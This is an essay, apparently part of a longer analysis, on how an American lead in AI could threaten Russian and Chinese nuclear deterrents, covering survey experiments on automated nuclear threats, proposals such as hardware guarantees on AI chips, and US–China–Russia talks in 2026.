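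Anti-satellite weapons would suit Russia particularly well. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a way to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans. One nuclear explosion could damage many satellites in a large constellation, but it would also damage satellites belonging to China and neutral countries. Russia may be having trouble with the project, since a satellite believed to be connected to it seemed to be spinning out of control in April 2025. China has more satellites to lose than Russia, so it would probably prefer jamming.

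China would have more reason than Russia to interfere with American AI projects, because it has a realistic chance of taking the lead if those projects slow down. It would probably try to steal models first, because open attacks of the kind described in the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction would risk a war with a country that still had far more nuclear weapons than China.

Hacking nuclear command systems would be more dangerous than hacking AI companies. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of war games in which officers, officials and academics from around the world played through a crisis. Many players who had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, 11–21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The players faced no real consequences, so the percentages are a poor forecast, but the results suggest that people in a crisis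 may find it hard to resist using such an exploit.

An attack on China's command system could also draw a nuclear response, despite China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China might respond in the same way to any non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of those forces or the network that controls them. An American cyber operation could be such an attack.

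Russia is more likely than China to let other people order a launch. The defence minister or the chief of the general staff must approve a launch order from Putin, and only these three men are believed to have the briefcases used to send one. If AI-guided weapons made all three easy to kill at once, Russia could give briefcases to more officials within days. It already has the Perimeter system for passing on launch authority, while China has no known equivalent.

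The order of this list would depend partly on how suddenly the lead appeared. A government could build silos and submarines if it had watched the United States launch tracking satellites for five years. If it learned overnight that American software had been following its trucks, it could use only the fast responses, several of which are among the most dangerous.

### An experiment on automated threats

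Automated launch would be the most dangerous response, but it might appeal to a state because it could make its nuclear threats more convincing. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms-control officials discuss why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

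Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In a later version, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. Some participants read that humans would control the launch. Others read that AI would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

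The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely. Of those who read about the automated system, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of the other group.

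The second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to cross the line.

In the third experiment, conducted in October 2024, 117 British members of Parliament each saw the vague warning first and then the two explicit threats in random order.

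| Members of Parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimated chance of an accidental launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation hardly changed how likely the politicians thought nuclear use was, and the small difference could easily be chance. But support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the human one, equivalent to roughly ten of the 117 politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

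Their 2026 article simplifies these results by saying that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. Among politicians, who would have more influence over the decision, automation affected willingness to fight but not the credibility of the threat.

The experiment also tested a threat meant to protect an invasion, while a state worried about American AI would mainly want to guarantee retaliation against a first strike. Nobody asked the politicians whether an automated Russian system would make them less willing to support a disarming attack. It might, since killing Russia's leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. But the same system could also back threats like the one over Estonia, which gives Russia a second reason to want it.

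Russia would have trouble getting this benefit against a rival with much better AI. Respondents knew that the system was on because intelligence agencies had confirmed it. To convince a real American president, Russia would have to reveal something about how the system worked, and American hackers could use that information to look for a way in. They might be able to switch the system off, or they might set it off by mistake.

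## Whether the United States could reassure its rivals

Russia and China would have less reason to shorten their warning times or sabotage American data centres if they were sure their nuclear weapons would survive a disarming strike. The United States could try to give them that confidence while keeping its lead in AI. Besides promising not to attack, it would have to give up something it would need for such a strike, because a new president could break the promise.

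| Promise | How rivals could check it | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| To accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that Russia and China can retaliate and it won't try to change that | Only by seeing whether its budgets and forces fit the promise | Damage limitation, and some of its allies' confidence |
| To limit interceptors and tracking satellites | Satellites, telescopes and inspections before launch | Most of Golden Dome, and some surveillance for conventional war |
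| To leave NC3 and missile submarines alone | By searching their own networks and patrol areas for intruders | Some spying, and the option of stopping retaliation at its source |
| To limit computing power for military research | Chip records, inspections, and devices attached to the chips | Faster weapons research, and perhaps part of its lead |

The easiest way for the United States to reassure its rivals would be a declaration of mutual vulnerability. American governments have avoided making one to China, partly because it could worry allies such as Japan. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin came close on November 19, 2026, in a joint statement described in Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which implies that no disarming strike can succeed. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used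 the same words in 1985, and Reagan carried on with his plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The words would mean more if the United States also cancelled a programme, such as its interceptors in orbit.

A cap on interceptors is easier to check, but the same number might not reassure both Russia and China. Suppose the United States agreed to a cap of 100 interceptors, each with today's 55% chance of a hit. Assume also that misses are independent and that there are no decoys. If a Russian submarine fired 64 warheads, about 20 would get through. If China had only a dozen warheads left after a first strike, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each and would have about a 98% chance of stopping them all. China would therefore want a much lower cap than Russia would.

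Tracking satellites are harder to limit because the radar that follows missile trucks can also follow tanks and warships. A cap below the 50 satellites needed in MacDonald's simulations might reassure China, but the United States would lose coverage it wants in case of a war over Taiwan. The cap would also have to include commercial satellites, because the United States could buy images from them.

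A promise to leave command networks and missile submarines alone would require the most equal sacrifices, since Russia and China could make the same promise in return. But hackers who break into a network to spy on it can often disrupt it too, so the United States would have to give up some intelligence. If Russia searched its network and found no intruders, it couldn't tell whether the United States had kept its promise or hidden its access well. The United States could also keep its attack submarines out of agreed areas, where the rival's own sensors might detect a violation. China would gain a lot from this, because it keeps only about one missile submarine at sea at a time. But the United States would probably refuse to keep its navy out of any part of the South China Sea, because it rejects most of China's claims there.

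Limits on computing power would affect the AI lead most directly. Governments could count AI chips, but companies own most of them, and the same chips can be used to design a medicine or an interceptor. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would suit AI. They noted that governments have tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies do most AI research. A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If better algorithms halved every year the computing power needed for a given result, the same chips could do eight times as much after three years.

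### Guarantees built into AI chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose checking what AI chips do without exposing all of their owners' secrets. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", and the device would disable itself if someone tampered with it. The guarantee processor could report facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing went into training a model. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above an agreed size until the model passed certain tests.

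Reports alone would give limited protection, because a country could stop providing them at any moment. Rules enforced by the devices would last longer, because the devices would accept a new rule only if all or most of the participating countries had signed it cryptographically. The United States could get around the rules by starting to make chips without the device, but its rivals would have some time to react.

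China would have to trust the device first. If the two countries couldn't agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor and put both in every device, which would lock down if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to look for hidden changes. If they examined one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices:

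1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This would make large-scale cheating risky. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, and the same inspection would catch that device 0.1% of the time.

Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of guarantee that such devices might support. A "balance of power" guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead in AI, by capping the computing power used to train models, sharing the best models, or letting rivals veto new ones. A "sovereignty" guarantee would let the leader keep its advantage as long as it didn't develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents.

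To lead and still reassure its rivals, the United States would need a sovereignty guarantee. This would be much harder to check than a treaty banning a known technology such as advanced missile defence, because a rival would also worry about inventions that nobody had foreseen. To rule those out, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might become more feasible if AI systems running on monitored chips did most of the research, though they expect it to be intrusive and very difficult even then.

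Engineers would have to solve several problems before a nuclear power could rely on monitored chips. Nobody has shown that an enclosure could keep out a government with years to attack it. Countries would have to register or retire the powerful chips they already own. A military might also swap its monitored chips for unrestricted ones when a war began. The hardest problem may be writing the rules. Aarne and Petrie say that it would be hard for a chip to detect even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. It would be at least as hard to detect whether a program that finds trucks in radar images was being used to look for nuclear launchers or ordinary artillery.

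### Software that leaves nothing to count

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that satellites could see. In 1983, for example, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites could not detect software that searches old intelligence data for trucks that carry missiles.

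A limit on computing power wouldn't catch it either. China covers about 9.6 million km². Suppose one AI chip could search 100 radar images a second, each covering one square kilometre. Then 27 chips could search the whole country every hour. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Training the model might take far more computing, but a company could have already trained it for civilian customers.

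The United States couldn't easily let Chinese inspectors examine the program. If the inspectors learned which trucks it could find, China would change how it hid them, and the United States would lose the ability to find them in a conventional war too. If the Americans showed a weaker version, the inspectors couldn't tell. Even from an honest demonstration, they would learn little about what next month's model could do.

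Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that people overstate the danger of AI advancing too fast for any agreement to keep up, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. This argument is good when applied to satellites and interceptors, but weaker for software that intelligence analysts already use, since they could install a better version without retraining troops.

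The United States might do better to limit the weapons that would use the program's results. A perfect list of Chinese targets is less threatening if the United States has too few warheads to hit them. Hitting China's desert silos and mobile launchers would take about 904 warheads. Trump told Fox News in November that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more. That would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to about 1,700, still nearly twice the number needed. A deeper cut might reassure China, but the United States also wants enough warheads to deter Russia.

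A treaty could also protect each country's right to hide its missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned deliberate concealment that would stop satellites from checking compliance, which made sense when finding a weapon was very different from being able to destroy it. A new agreement could allow inspectors to count missile trucks in their garrisons and then let each country hide them. The United States would know how many missile trucks China had but not where they were, and China wouldn't have to trust American claims about software.

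### Whether the leader has a reason to sign

Pimpale accepts that a treaty could in principle cap satellites, interceptors or the computing used for military research. But he thinks that the leading country would have no incentive to join if only its rival gained, and that arms-control treaties have worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. Trump reasoned similarly in September 2026, when he ruled out slowing American AI or opening it up to China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, longer than most published tests suggest.

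The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial counterexample. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the United States was planning one with more advanced technology. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two governments reduced the limit to one site in 1974. The treaty also banned interceptors in orbit. A companion agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at a time when the Soviet Union was adding them and the United States wasn't.

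The United States therefore gave up a technical advantage in return for a limit on something that worried it. Pimpale could reply that each side gave up about as much as the other, as his theory requires. But the trade also shows that a weaker rival can give the stronger state a reason to accept limits by offering a limit of its own. For example, China could offer to stop at 1,000 warheads, and Russia could offer to give up its plan for a nuclear weapon in orbit.

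The United States also gave up less in 1972 than it seemed to. The Senate had come within one vote of blocking the missile defence system in 1969, and the United States closed its only site within months of finishing it in 1975. It would probably find a working AI advantage much harder to trade away. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recalls that the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence plan. By 2002 Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The United States left the 1972 treaty that year, and Russia abandoned START II in response.

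Pimpale's objection also understates what the leading state would gain by reassuring its rivals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American tracking made Russia rely more on launch on warning, and this raised the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1% a year to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the total risk would rise from about 2% to nearly 10%. Any such launch would target American cities, so a president would have reason to give something up to prevent it.

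This reason is strongest when the lead is big enough to frighten Russia but too small for the United States to disarm it. A president who expected to be able to disarm Russia within a few years might accept the risk in the meantime. A president who wanted only to calm Russia could also hold back a few programmes without signing a treaty, and could restart them later.

The leader might also sign an agreement to protect its AI projects. Aarne and Petrie think leading countries would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let them keep most of the benefits of AI and give rivals less reason to attack. But they expect lagging countries to push early for a balance-of-power guarantee, while those countries still have leverage. If China waited, it might discover a new threat to its missiles only after it had fallen too far behind to bargain. China would therefore want a guarantee that ended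 the American lead, while the United States would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which is the hardest kind to check.

Three countries would also have to agree. Perry World House doubts that Cold War-style arms control can work for three nuclear peers. If each insisted on having as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of limits could satisfy them all.

### What the governments have agreed

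The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons might stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, but it wouldn't stop a president from ordering a disarming strike using a target list that AI had compiled. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to the principle. He wants them to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, accept independent audits, and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Russia could hardly make that last change while its missile silos and mobile launchers were becoming easier to destroy.

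In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI for the first time as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

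None of these topics concerns whether Chinese missiles would survive an attack, but the incident channel could still help in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by mistake, the United States could quickly explain, though China would have to believe the explanation.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

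The American and Chinese armed forces have also been talking. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two countries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and a working group on the subject met for the first time in Washington on November 2–3. Such channels can fail when they are most useful. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

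Contacts on nuclear weapons themselves have been more limited. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States and China last held nuclear arms-control talks in November 2023. The Biden administration met Russian officials three times to discuss strategic stability, then broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Trump met Putin alone in Shenzhen, for the first time since Alaska in 2025, but they announced no new limits on nuclear forces.

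In their joint declaration in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format for it, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. They also said they were committed to strategic stability, which is the closest any of these statements comes to addressing survivability. However, they didn't limit anything that could threaten a deterrent. Xi did leave out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms-control talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed.
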